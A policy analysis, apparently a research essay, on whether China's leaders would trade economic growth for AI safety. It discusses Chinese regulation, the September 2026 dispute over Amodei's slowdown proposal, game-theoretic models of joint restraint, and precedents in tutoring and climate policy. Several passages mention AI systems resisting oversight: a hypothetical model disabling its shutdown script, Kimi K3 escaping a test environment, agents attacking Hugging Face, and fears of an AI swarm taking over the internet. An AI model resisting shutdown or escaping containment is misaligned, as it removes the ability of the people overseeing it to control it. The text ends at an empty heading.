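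Following the guidelines takes engineers' time, but much of that work is in the companies' own interest. A bank probably wouldn't buy an agent it couldn't stop halfway through a mistaken payment. The guidelines show that regulators take misbehaving agents seriously, but they are poor evidence that regulators would sacrifice growth for safety, because in this case making agents safer mostly helps sell them too.

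#### A law that keeps being delayed

China announced in June 2023 that it would write a general AI law, and observers expected a first draft in late 2024. The government delayed the plan and made gradual changes to existing rules instead. The news site ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If "life cycle" includes training, the standards could cover unreleased models, which the 2023 rules left out.

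A general law takes longer to write than a ministry's rules, so the delay alone doesn't prove a lack of interest. But in 2023 seven agencies took only three months to turn a draft on generative AI into binding rules. If officials had thought loss of control equally urgent, they could have issued a short rule on shutdown tests without waiting for the law. They might reply that nobody yet knows how to test for the danger reliably, which is a reasonable argument against a detailed rule but a weaker one against requiring companies to report escapes.

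During the loosening after 2022, the Party began to require that new regulations be assessed for their likely economic effects, especially on business confidence, which gave the planning commission a way to defend growth. A safety rule that would slow companies down therefore has to overcome economic objections before it takes effect. This resembles a default in favour of development, although regulators with strong evidence of danger might still win.

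### Standards as a way to avoid the choice

In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer judged that Beijing "weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice". They also thought China hoped to pursue those opportunities while still limiting the risks. In their view, China's AI policy community expects technical standards and model tests to make this possible. Experts from government and industry can write standards together and revise them as the technology changes. If these worked well, companies would build safer models and the government wouldn't need heavy regulation.

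Standards suit the way China already governs AI. The Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* describes a 2024 national guide that set technical benchmarks for areas such as safety evaluation, alongside laws and more flexible principles. A shared test can also help development, because companies can prepare for it if they know what regulators will check. Sheehan and Singer cautioned, though, that China's standards were still immature and its system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's.

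A safety standard avoids the choice between growth and safety only while models pass it. Suppose a Chinese company builds a model that would close the gap with its American rivals. A required test finds that the model disables its own shutdown script in one run out of fifty, and the engineers think a repair would take four months. If officials let the company release the model anyway, they are treating the standard as optional. Making the company wait would mean accepting a loss of growth, and perhaps of military advantage, to reduce the risk. An easy repair would preserve both growth and safety, as Zeng hopes, but officials can't know that every repair will be easy.

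Standards could still make a sacrifice more likely. Officials have little basis for ordering a delay without a test, but a standard would let them cite a failure on a test that the company's own experts helped to define. The finished standards on labelling AI-generated content are a poor guide to how fast a costly standard on loss of control would advance, because concern about what the public sees has driven most of China's binding AI regulation.

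### Whether 2026 changes the judgement

The rhetoric has changed more than the practice since Sheehan and Singer wrote. In 2026 Xi publicly called for measures against loss of control, and *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival. Chinese leaders no longer talk mainly about opportunity. But the phrase "equal weight" was already in the 2023 rules, and the newer formula, which pairs faster AI with quicker safeguards, still presupposes rapid development.

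In practice, officials have given developers more detailed instructions and promised legislation, but none of the five policies requires a company to hold back a powerful model because people might lose control of it. On this evidence, Sheehan and Singer's judgement about practice still holds. They also suggested that Beijing may be starting to take seriously safety talk that had been mostly symbolic. That has become more plausible, because regulators now tell developers how to prepare for agents that misbehave.

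The evidence fits two of the possible rankings about equally well. Chinese leaders may give development much more weight than safety. Or they may favour development by default until the danger becomes clear enough, which would explain why they have added safeguards as models have become more capable.

Chinese experts may be open to a change of policy. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that officials pushed back against calls for a slowdown, but the country's technology and policy communities were sceptical, not wholly opposed. Hu was similarly cautious in the *Science and Technology Daily*. After describing the American debate, Hu concluded that it seemed inadvisable either to ignore safety or to pay it too much attention, and left open how fast AI should develop.

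## Refusing to slow alone and refusing to slow together

Chinese officials rejected calls for an AI slowdown in September 2026 in response to an American proposal that also asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. Their response shows that Beijing disliked those terms, but not whether China's leaders would slow down if the United States did too.

### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

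The exchange came at the end of a tense week. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) describes a separate dispute, in which American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models, a practice called distillation. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

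On Saturday the 12th Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had started to help build its own successors, and this process could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. By "pacing" he meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. He proposed three steps:

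1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and as far as each side can check that the other complies.

Amodei treats China in his plan both as a partner and as a rival to hold back. He wrote that worldwide pacing would require China's cooperation. But he thought the democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead, because a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing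 calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes his aim of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible".

The state-run tabloid Global Times replied on Sunday with an editorial calling the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", as Castillo and Chan report. It said the true agenda was "to attempt to curb China’s AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

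On Monday, when a reporter asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) adds that he wanted all parties to "jointly promote the open and inclusive development of AI".

The American government had already rejected the idea. On Sunday Donald Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, said that the United States was ahead of China, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins". Two days later the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China.

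### What Beijing turned down

Nobody with the power to slow American AI had offered to do so in return for Chinese restraint, so Xi Jinping had no American commitment to match. Amodei runs only one company, and his plan left coordination with China to governments.

Guo did not say what China would do if the United States slowed down, and he set no conditions. A spokesperson's remarks and a tabloid's editorial are fairly weak evidence of what the Politburo has decided. They show that Beijing saw political value in denouncing the essay, perhaps because Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September.

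They are even weaker evidence about fear. On the same Monday, Chinese regulators released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses agents that act on their own and AI that improves itself, the two dangers that had persuaded Amodei. The News International quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner, who saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

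Many Americans nevertheless treat China's position as settled. Thompson often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The weak point is "China won't", which could mean that China refuses unilateral restraint (slowing or limiting AI development whether or not rivals do the same) or that it refuses reciprocal restraint (doing so only if rivals verifiably do too). The argument holds only if China refuses reciprocal restraint, but people mostly support it with evidence that China refuses to slow down while America races.

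Amodei refuses that as well. If the democracies can slow only by the length of their lead, they must speed up again once China catches up. Bauschard, who criticises most of Amodei's reasoning about China, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Few people would conclude from this that either man is indifferent to AI risk.

### Three ways to rank four outcomes

If each country can either race or slow down, there are four possible outcomes. The table gives three ways China's leaders might rank them, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

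| Outcome | Development first | Wants a deal but would cheat | Prefers joint restraint to a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| China races, the US slows | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Both slow | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| China slows, the US races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leaders who put development first would rather see China and the United States both race than both slow down. They may still fear losing control of AI, but they think the added safety from slowing down would not make up for what they would lose.

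Chinese leaders who want a deal but would cheat on it prefer a joint slowdown to a race, and would like it even better if the Americans slowed down and China secretly didn't. When both sides think this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, they end up worse off than if both had slowed. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that this dynamic between the two countries is real.

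Leaders who prefer joint restraint would keep their promise to slow down even if they could break it unnoticed. They might think a lead in dangerous technology is worth little if no one can control it, or that a Chinese accident would hurt China first.

The difference between these last two rankings comes largely from beliefs about what a lead is worth. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that losing AI to China would be the end, because a superintelligent system could disable American cyber and nuclear forces. Sheehan doubts this and says nuclear specialists find it hard to accept. Chinese leaders who share Bessent's view of AI would be strongly tempted to cheat. Those who see AI more as a tool for factories and laboratories would gain less from a secret lead of a few months.

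If the United States is racing, China can either race too or slow down alone. Racing ranks above slowing alone in all three columns, by 3 to 1 or 2 to 1. A refusal to slow alone therefore fits all three rankings equally well and doesn't show which one Beijing holds.

The hostile reply to Amodei looks odd at first, because the table shows China better off in every column if the United States slows down, whatever China does. Even leaders who cared only about development should have welcomed an American slowdown, since it would have given Chinese companies time to catch up. Beijing may have been responding to the proposals on chips rather than to the slowdown. Some analysts already regard export controls as pacing that America forces on China. If Washington tightened the controls but ignored the call to slow its own companies, as Trump had just suggested it would, China would get the outcome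 it likes least in all three columns.

### Offers that would tell them apart

Outsiders would learn more from China's reaction to a joint slowdown, but only if the offer included ways to catch cheating.

| Offer | Development first | Wants a deal but would cheat | Prefers joint restraint to a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| China slows, the US keeps racing | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Both slow, and the deal ends as soon as either side cheats | Refuses | Accepts and complies | Accepts and complies |
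| Both slow, and nobody can check | Signs and races | Signs and races | Signs, and slows if it trusts the US |

A Chinese signature on an unverifiable agreement to slow AI development would be poor evidence that China had accepted restraint. Chinese leaders who put development first would gladly sign it, because they would most like the United States to slow down while China does not.

An offer of a verifiable deal to slow down together is a better test of leaders' priorities. If the deal collapses as soon as either country cheats, the choice is between both slowing and both racing. Leaders who put development first would rather race, while the other two kinds would prefer the deal. No American government has made China such an offer, so nobody has seen how Beijing would respond.

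How good would the checks have to be? The numbers in the earlier table only give an order, but suppose that they also measured how much each outcome was worth to Chinese leaders. A government tempted to cheat gets 3 by complying. If it cheats, it gets 4 when nobody notices and 2 when the Americans find out and start racing again. With a 30% chance of being caught, cheating is worth

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4,

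which is better than complying. With a 70% chance it is worth only 2.6. The government would comply whenever the chance of being caught was above one half.

Even leaders who prefer joint restraint could race if they distrusted the Americans. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that the United States would slow down. Slowing is then worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and racing is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, so they race. At 60%, slowing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so they slow down. An outsider who saw them racing could easily conclude that they were motivated by ambition when they were motivated by distrust.

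The United States could reduce that distrust by going first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

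An American pause during talks would put the American lead at risk, but it would help show what Chinese leaders want. Only leaders who prefer joint restraint would slow down in response to the pause alone. Leaders who would cheat on an agreement would keep racing during the talks and might drag them out, since each month of delay would bring them closer to the American frontier. They would agree to serious inspections only when they thought the pause was about to end. Leaders who put development first would stall in the same way and then reject the inspections.

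In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland quotes this passage, and the two also disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei spoke in September of an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks many years are necessary. That is far longer than the American lead, so his plan depends on China, whereas a short slowdown might not.

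The length of the slowdown matters to China as well. A government can prefer a three-month joint delay to racing but still prefer racing to a ten-year delay, just as the leaders in the invented example accepted testing that set development back by 20 units but refused it at 100. A short joint trial would risk less for both sides than Lifland's pause, but China's agreement to it would be little evidence that China would accept the longer slowdown he thinks is necessary.

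### Chinese objections to slowing together

Chinese officials, scholars and engineers have reasons to dislike even a joint slowdown, most obviously that China is behind. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, interviewed in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), says that Chinese models still trail the best American systems and notes that Moonshot admitted this in its technical report on Kimi K3. If both countries stopped today, the United States would stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) predicts that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently second.

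American companies have given Beijing grounds for this worry. Anthropic argued in a paper with two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage. A Chinese official who read it would have reason to ask whether a slowdown was meant to make AI safer or to preserve America's lead.

Export controls add to the problem because people who have watched them expand may expect a narrow agreement on AI safety to expand too. By Cai's account, the first Trump administration restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration limited exports of advanced computing products and chipmaking equipment in 2022, then added high-bandwidth memory, more equipment and software in 2024. Officials called this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but Cai says the yard kept growing.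 Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that Beijing's question is what cooperation on safety would look like while America restricted China's access to computing power.

Many Chinese commentators also doubt that American warnings are sincere. An expert in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless". Experts cited in another Global Times report, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), said that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused were both trying to contain China. Anyone who believes this will distrust every American proposal, whatever it contains. Trump made this suspicion easier to hold when he called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in the week after the essay. A Chinese official may wonder why an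 American company keeps talking about a danger that the American president thinks is invented.

The distrust extends beyond state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. He keeps working on it because other companies' models would end his career even if he held back, which is the argument against slowing down alone, applied to one engineer. Liu wants the most capable AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that.

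Another objection concerns sovereignty. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, and called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk after years of narrowing the gap. Cai, who favours cooperation on many AI risks, expects it to exclude core model capability, training data, advanced chips and military uses in the near term. A slowdown would directly limit core model capability.

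Chinese laboratories may also think they can leave the safety work to others. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers who can build on the results of American laboratories' struggles with alignment and security. A company that expects to copy safety measures later has less reason to slow down now.

Huawei's Eric Xu suggested that Chinese developers may have to speed up before they can feel the risks, which seems to take this logic to an extreme. His remark does not prove that Chinese industry rejects any slowdown. He said "may", and Thorbecke noted in October 2026 that he also acknowledged the need for balance. He runs a company that American controls have hit hard, not a ministry, and nobody had offered him a joint slowdown.

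His reasoning has a gap. Kimi K3 had already escaped a test environment in August, so at least one Chinese model was advanced enough to show the problem. And if developers must feel a danger before they guard against it, they will start only once their systems can do harm.

### Which objections would survive fair terms

Some of these are objections to the terms of a deal, and better terms could answer them. The worry about staying second forever depends on what "slowing down" means. Suppose that American models score 100 on some scale of ability and Chinese models 90, and that both improve by 20 points a year, which puts China six months behind. There are at least three ways for both to slow down:

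- **A freeze.** Both stop where they are, and the scores stay at 100 and 90.
- **Half speed.** Both improve by 10 points a year. The gap stays at 10 points, but China now needs a year to reach today's American level.
- **A shared ceiling.** Neither may go above 110. The Americans get there in six months and wait, and China draws level six months later.

A shared ceiling would remove the follower's objection. It would also eliminate the American lead, which Amodei wants to keep as large as possible, so Americans would most dislike the terms that suit China best. Salib suggests that Washington threaten throttling to bring China to a mutual deal. The threat would make a race less attractive to Beijing and so might persuade even leaders who put development first, but it would also confirm what Global Times has long said about American intentions.

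Washington could answer the objection to chip controls by relaxing them in stages as China complied with a deal. This would be hard to arrange, because the United States couldn't take chips back if the deal collapsed and because, as Cai notes, three successive administrations have treated advanced computing as a matter of national security. But the dispute would still be about terms. If the Chinese government dropped its opposition once the controls eased, it would show that it could accept restraint.

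A fairer text would not remove distrust about whether the Americans would keep to it. Inspections could reduce that distrust, but they would bring back the question of sovereignty. In Amodei's first step, outside evaluators have nearly the same access as employees. A Chinese version that satisfied Washington might put foreigners inside DeepSeek, and the American version might put Chinese experts inside Anthropic, which neither government would like. Beijing could drop its complaint that American companies were writing the rules if Chinese officials helped write them, but even the fairest terms would not remove an objection to any foreign check on Chinese laboratories. Such an objection would make a verifiable deal almost impossible, even if Chinese leaders sincerely preferred joint restraint.

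Two other objections have little to do with the terms of an agreement, so better terms wouldn't remove them. Developers who think their models aren't yet dangerous, or that they can borrow American safety methods in time, see little benefit in any slowdown. A serious accident at a Chinese laboratory would probably do more to change their minds than an American concession.

The last is ambition, which was already plain in China's 2017 plan. A shared ceiling would suit Xi if he wants China to draw level with the United States, but any ceiling would hinder him if he wants China to pull ahead. If Chinese negotiators turned down an offer of a shared ceiling, looser chip controls and inspections that they had helped to design, outsiders would have good reason to think that China puts development first.

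## Cases in which Beijing put another goal ahead of growth

China's leaders do not give development absolute priority. In 2021, during a wider crackdown on technology companies, they wrecked a profitable industry for the sake of another goal by banning for-profit tutoring in school subjects. They also came to take the distant danger of climate change seriously, but gave up much less to reduce it.

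### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

On 3 November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the financial technology company founded by Jack Ma, who had just publicly criticised Beijing's regulation of finance. The $37 billion listing would have been the largest in history (Fortune, 2021). In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba, the online retailer that Ma also founded, 18.23 billion yuan ($2.78 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for abusing its dominant position (Huo and Liu, 2021, *Alibaba Group fined $2.78 billion for abusing dominant market position*). Officials also investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in New York, and eventually fined it $1.2 billion.

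The fines were a small part of the cost. TechNode (2021) calculated that Alibaba's came to about a week and a half of revenue. Regulators also made Ant restructure to look more like a bank, and the investment firm Fidelity expected this to cut Ant's value by about $150 billion, or roughly half. By July 2023, Ant and Alibaba together had lost about $850 billion in value, according to Deccan Herald.

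Start-ups suffered too. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, compared 41 industries closely tied to the big internet platforms with 127 others, before and after China issued antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021. Monthly investments in the closely tied industries fell by 22.66% relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37%. Other parts of the economy did better, since Chinese start-ups as a whole raised a record $131 billion that year, according to EMARKETER's *China’s tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*.

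Officials took their strongest action against tutoring companies. In July 2021 they told those that taught school subjects for profit to become non-profits or close. They wanted to lighten pupils' workload and reduce inequality. The number of tutoring centres fell from 124,000 to 9,728, according to education ministry figures in Global Times' *Private educational institutions in China are slashed by about 90 percent*.

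*The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared cities with many children, which had more tutoring to lose, with cities that had few. It estimated that the ban eliminated more than 3 million job openings in four months and at least 11 billion yuan of value-added tax revenue in 18 months. Arts and sports classes also shrank, although the government wanted to encourage them. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, lost 90% of its market value and laid off 60,000 people, according to Cornell Policy Review's *The Chinese Double Reduction Policy*.

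These losses are evidence of leaders' priorities only if the leaders expected them. Singer and Sheehan think the economy's 8.4% growth in 2021 made the crackdown's economic damage look tolerable, so Beijing may have expected to lose less than it did. Within a year of the Ant decision, Xi had confirmed his support for markets by opening a new stock exchange in Beijing, and Vice Premier Liu He had assured investors that the government still supported private enterprise. Leaders must have expected the tutoring industry to shrink, though, because they banned it from making profits.

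### What Beijing reversed and what it kept

In 2022 China's economy grew by only 3.1%, its second-lowest rate in at least forty years. Pandemic lockdowns and a property crisis contributed to the slowdown, so the figure doesn't show how much of it the crackdown caused. Then, in November, the release of ChatGPT showed Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind.

The government eased the campaign in steps. Regulators resumed issuing video game licences to Tencent and NetEase in 2022, and in January 2023 they let Didi sign up new users again (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). In July 2023 they fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) and Tencent 2.99 billion yuan, and investors took the fines as a sign that the campaign was over (Fortune, 2023). The government released the softened rules on generative AI the same month.

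Tutoring companies got no such relief. In October 2022 the education minister, Huai Jinpeng, told legislators that the government would not slow its efforts to regulate them (China Daily, *Regulation on tutoring institutions to remain for all-around development*, 2022). His ministry tightened its oversight again in March 2025 (Zhao, *China strengthens oversight of off-campus educational bodies*, 2025). One likely reason for the difference is that Alibaba and Tencent build AI models, which China needed to catch up, while tutoring centres did little to help with that.

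The tutoring ban is therefore the best evidence that Beijing can stick to an expensive policy when growth is weak. The policy may not even have worked. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) surveyed households for *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* and found that it had increased both tutoring enrolment and family spending on tutoring. Chinese officials can reasonably object that nobody knows whether a slowdown would make AI safer, but they banned tutoring despite similar uncertainty.

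### Confidence and control

Singer and Sheehan explain these reversals by arguing that Beijing generally uses technology to drive growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and tightens control when it feels strong. They divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | How Chinese AI looked to Beijing | The economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Behind America | Growing by about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
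| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in fields such as facial recognition | Strong rebound in 2021 | Fines, investigations, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Weak | Looser rules, more power for economic planners |
| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Near the frontier after DeepSeek's R1 model | Still weak | Mixed |

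In the last period, the two influences conflict for the first time. Chinese AI looks strong, which should lead to control, but the economy is weak, which should lead to leniency. Policy in early 2025 mixed the two. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to surrender their passports, and provincial authorities screened the company's potential investors, while local governments rushed to adopt its models.

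The rule is drawn from only four periods and doesn't fit all of them neatly. Policy was lenient in the "Go-Go" years even though the economy was healthy, so feeling behind in technology may matter more than weak growth. The rule does mean that any statement about China's top priority needs a date. For example, the leaders who ruined the tutoring companies in 2021 were courting technology companies two years later.

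A percentage point of growth matters more to a government when the economy is growing at 3% than when it is growing at 8%. The same leaders could therefore refuse a safety measure in a bad year and accept it in a good one, without any change in their values.

If the rule holds for AI safety, Beijing would be most willing to restrain its developers when it felt secure in its technology, and American efforts to keep China behind would make it less willing. But the "control" Beijing exerted when it felt confident in 2021 was mostly political, so renewed confidence might bring only tighter censorship.

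### How climate change became China's own concern

In *How China became climate-pilled*, the China analyst Kyle Chan (2026) thinks climate policy is a better guide to how AI safety might become a higher priority in Beijing. He argues that Chinese policymakers really believe climate change is dangerous, but came to that view late and for their own reasons.

China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but it resisted binding limits on its emissions. Peak electricity demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%, and blackouts were common. Officials worried more about powering factories than about the climate, and argued that rich countries had caused the problem. Some commentators spoke of a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋) by the West to hold China back, much as Global Times now describes American proposals to slow AI.

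Chan dates the change to the late 2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China, and their 2006 National Assessment Report found that it was already threatening ecosystems and food supplies. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, and public denial of climate change disappeared, though Chan notes that censors may have contributed to this.

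Although the Chinese government now had its own evidence of the danger, it did not immediately accept limits on emissions. In 2007, a year after the assessment, President Hu Jintao said in a speech that economic development and people's livelihoods were the "foremost priority" for most developing countries, and that developed countries should cut emissions first.

Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers must come to see AI safety as a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. He argues that they don't have to believe superintelligence is near, because cyberattacks, biological risks and runaway systems are reason enough to act.

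### What China gave up for the climate

Carbon Brief's *Q&A* explains that China's five-year plans have included targets since 2011 for carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. The target for 2021 to 2025 was an 18% cut, and China achieved 17.7%. Cui's *Momentum Without Policy Ambition* points out that the plan for 2026 to 2030 lowers the target to 17% and sets no hard cap on emissions and no date for coal use to peak.

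Such a target restrains growth very little. If the economy grew by 5% a year, output would be about 28% larger after five years. Emissions per unit would be 17% lower, so total emissions could be

1.28 × 0.83 ≈ 1.06

times their old level. China could emit 6% more and still meet its target.

China installs more solar and wind power each year than all other countries combined and makes most of the world's batteries and electric vehicles, according to Ding and Seligsohn (2026) in *An Accidental Climate Revolution*. Li (2026) observed in *Made in China* that when delegates met for the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the only electric cars on the streets came from two Chinese companies, BYD and Great Wall Motors. At the conference itself, Chinese negotiators resisted stronger language and offered only a modest new pledge.

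Clean technology also serves China's security. The country imports more oil and gas than any other, and an enemy couldn't cut off its solar power with a blockade. Eco-Business' *How climate became China’s strategy for survival and security* describes the shift to clean technology as a strategy for national survival. Beijing might have made many of the same investments even if it had no interest in the climate.

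Chan replies that if Beijing cared only about energy security, it would burn coal, which China has in abundance, and wouldn't work so hard to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. This is somewhat persuasive, especially for heavy industry, but moving away from coal also reduces smog, which used to be severe in Chinese cities. Still, nobody could be sure in 2011 that clean technology would be so profitable, so concern about the climate may have helped persuade leaders to take the risk.

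On balance, China's concern about the climate has coincided with its own advantage more often than it has required sacrifice. *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, by Myllyvirta and Schäpe, finds that the plan for 2026 to 2030 strongly supports clean energy but lacks strong, measurable limits on emissions or fossil fuels. But Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, who called the plan disappointing in a forum run by DigiChina, added that Chinese clean-energy plans tend to promise too little and then deliver more.

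### Where loss of control stands

The crackdown, the tutoring ban and climate policy differ in ways that may explain how much Beijing was willing to give up.

| | Technology companies | Tutoring | Climate change | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the harm visible in China? | Yes | Yes, to most parents | Yes, in droughts and damaged crops | Barely; the best-known incidents happened abroad |
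| Was the Party's rule at stake? | Yes | Partly | Indirectly, through food and disasters | Yes in principle, but leaders may not feel it |
| Did action bring profit? | No | No | Yes | Some from reliable products, none from holding back a model |
| Were foreigners asking for it? | No | No | Yes, for decades | Yes |
| What did Beijing give up? | A lot, then it retreated | Most of an industry | Little | Little so far |

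Beijing gave up the most growth where the pressure to act came from inside China. At the legislative meetings in 2021, delegates filed dozens of proposals on pupils' workload and tutoring, according to a vice-minister quoted on the website of China's State Council. No similar group in China is pressing for action on loss of control of AI. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 lists only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as examples of AI's dangers, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Leaders approve such plans collectively, so the omission is some evidence of their priorities. The September 2026 frontier-risk report linked to the internet regulator may be the closest AI equivalent so far to the 2006 climate assessment.

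The crackdown also had the backing of a powerful agency, the Cyberspace Administration, which greatly expanded its authority in those years and so had its own reasons to support it. By contrast, Channing Lee finds that the Chinese officials and scientists who work on frontier AI risks have far less institutional influence than the security and industrial ministries. They might have a stronger ally in an agency that stood to gain power by testing frontier models.

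AI safety is harder to make profitable than clean energy. In 2010 Al Gore, the former American vice president, spent nearly eight hours in Beijing showing slides about melting glaciers and collapsing bridges to 300 officials, executives and volunteers. Ding and Seligsohn recall that almost every questioner asked what the solution was. Chinese companies later built solar panels and sold them to the world. AI safety has no comparable product. Customers will pay for an agent that they can interrupt, but nobody pays a company to leave its strongest model unreleased.

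Foreign pressure may do less harm than the reaction to Dario Amodei's September essay suggests, as long as it isn't combined with an attack on China. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that in June and July 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media reported these statements, but the government did not respond. It objected only when Amodei combined the idea with calls for tighter chip controls and warnings about the Communist Party. They add that some influential people in Chinese AI policy have privately shown interest in pacing AI development.

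Fear of unemployment shows that an AI risk can quickly become a higher priority once it is a domestic concern. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that over two years this fear spread from ordinary people to policy experts and, as far as he can tell, to senior officials. The Party now worries about the public's anxiety as well. Employment appears repeatedly in the new five-year plan, and the government has announced a separate policy document on it. People can easily picture losing a job, the Party has long feared unrest, and Beijing didn't need foreigners to raise the subject.

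A few cases can't prove that these conditions cause Beijing to act, especially as it did act in most of them. Several conditions also occurred together in the crackdown and the tutoring ban, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. Neither campaign did much to help a rival country, but Chinese leaders might think that holding back their best AI model would give America a military advantage. They could therefore refuse to hold it back even if they were willing to destroy another industry worth billions.

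Climate change also differs from uncontrollable AI in its timing. China joined the climate panel in 1988 and put clean technology at the centre of a five-year plan 23 years later, in 2011. Droughts and floods worsened slowly enough for twelve agencies to study them for four years. Officials might not have even a few days to respond if an AI system escaped human control.

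## Which claim a partnership argument needs

Many arguments for working with Beijing on AI risk start from Chinese fear. The usual version goes like this:

1. China's leaders fear losing control of AI.
2. Whoever fears a danger will act to reduce it.
3. Joint action with the United States would reduce this danger.
4. So China's leaders will cooperate.

The evidence supports the first premise fairly well, at least if fearing a danger means believing in it and wanting to prepare. The second premise is weak because "act" can mean two things. It can mean doing something about the danger, as the smoker does when he books his yearly scan. Nearly everyone who is afraid does that much, but in this sense the conclusion covers only cooperation that requires little sacrifice. "Act" can also mean doing whatever the danger requires, including giving up growth or military power. The conclusion then covers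 even a slowdown, but the premise includes the sacrifice claim. Anyone who accepts the premise in the mild sense and the conclusion in the strong one has accepted the sacrifice claim without noticing.

The third premise is also incomplete, because even leaders who fear uncontrollable AI may leave safety work to others if they expect to copy American methods later.

A better argument would be about one measure at a time:

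1. China's leaders want to avoid a certain outcome.
2. A particular joint measure would make that outcome less likely than it would otherwise be.
3. They value that reduction more than what they would have to give up for it.
4. They expect the United States to do its part.
5. So they will agree to the measure.

A government might sign an agreement to prevent an outcome other than loss of control, such as an accidental war or a terrorist attack. The third premise may hold for one measure and fail for another, so nobody can settle it for "cooperation" in general.

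### An argument from Chinese statements

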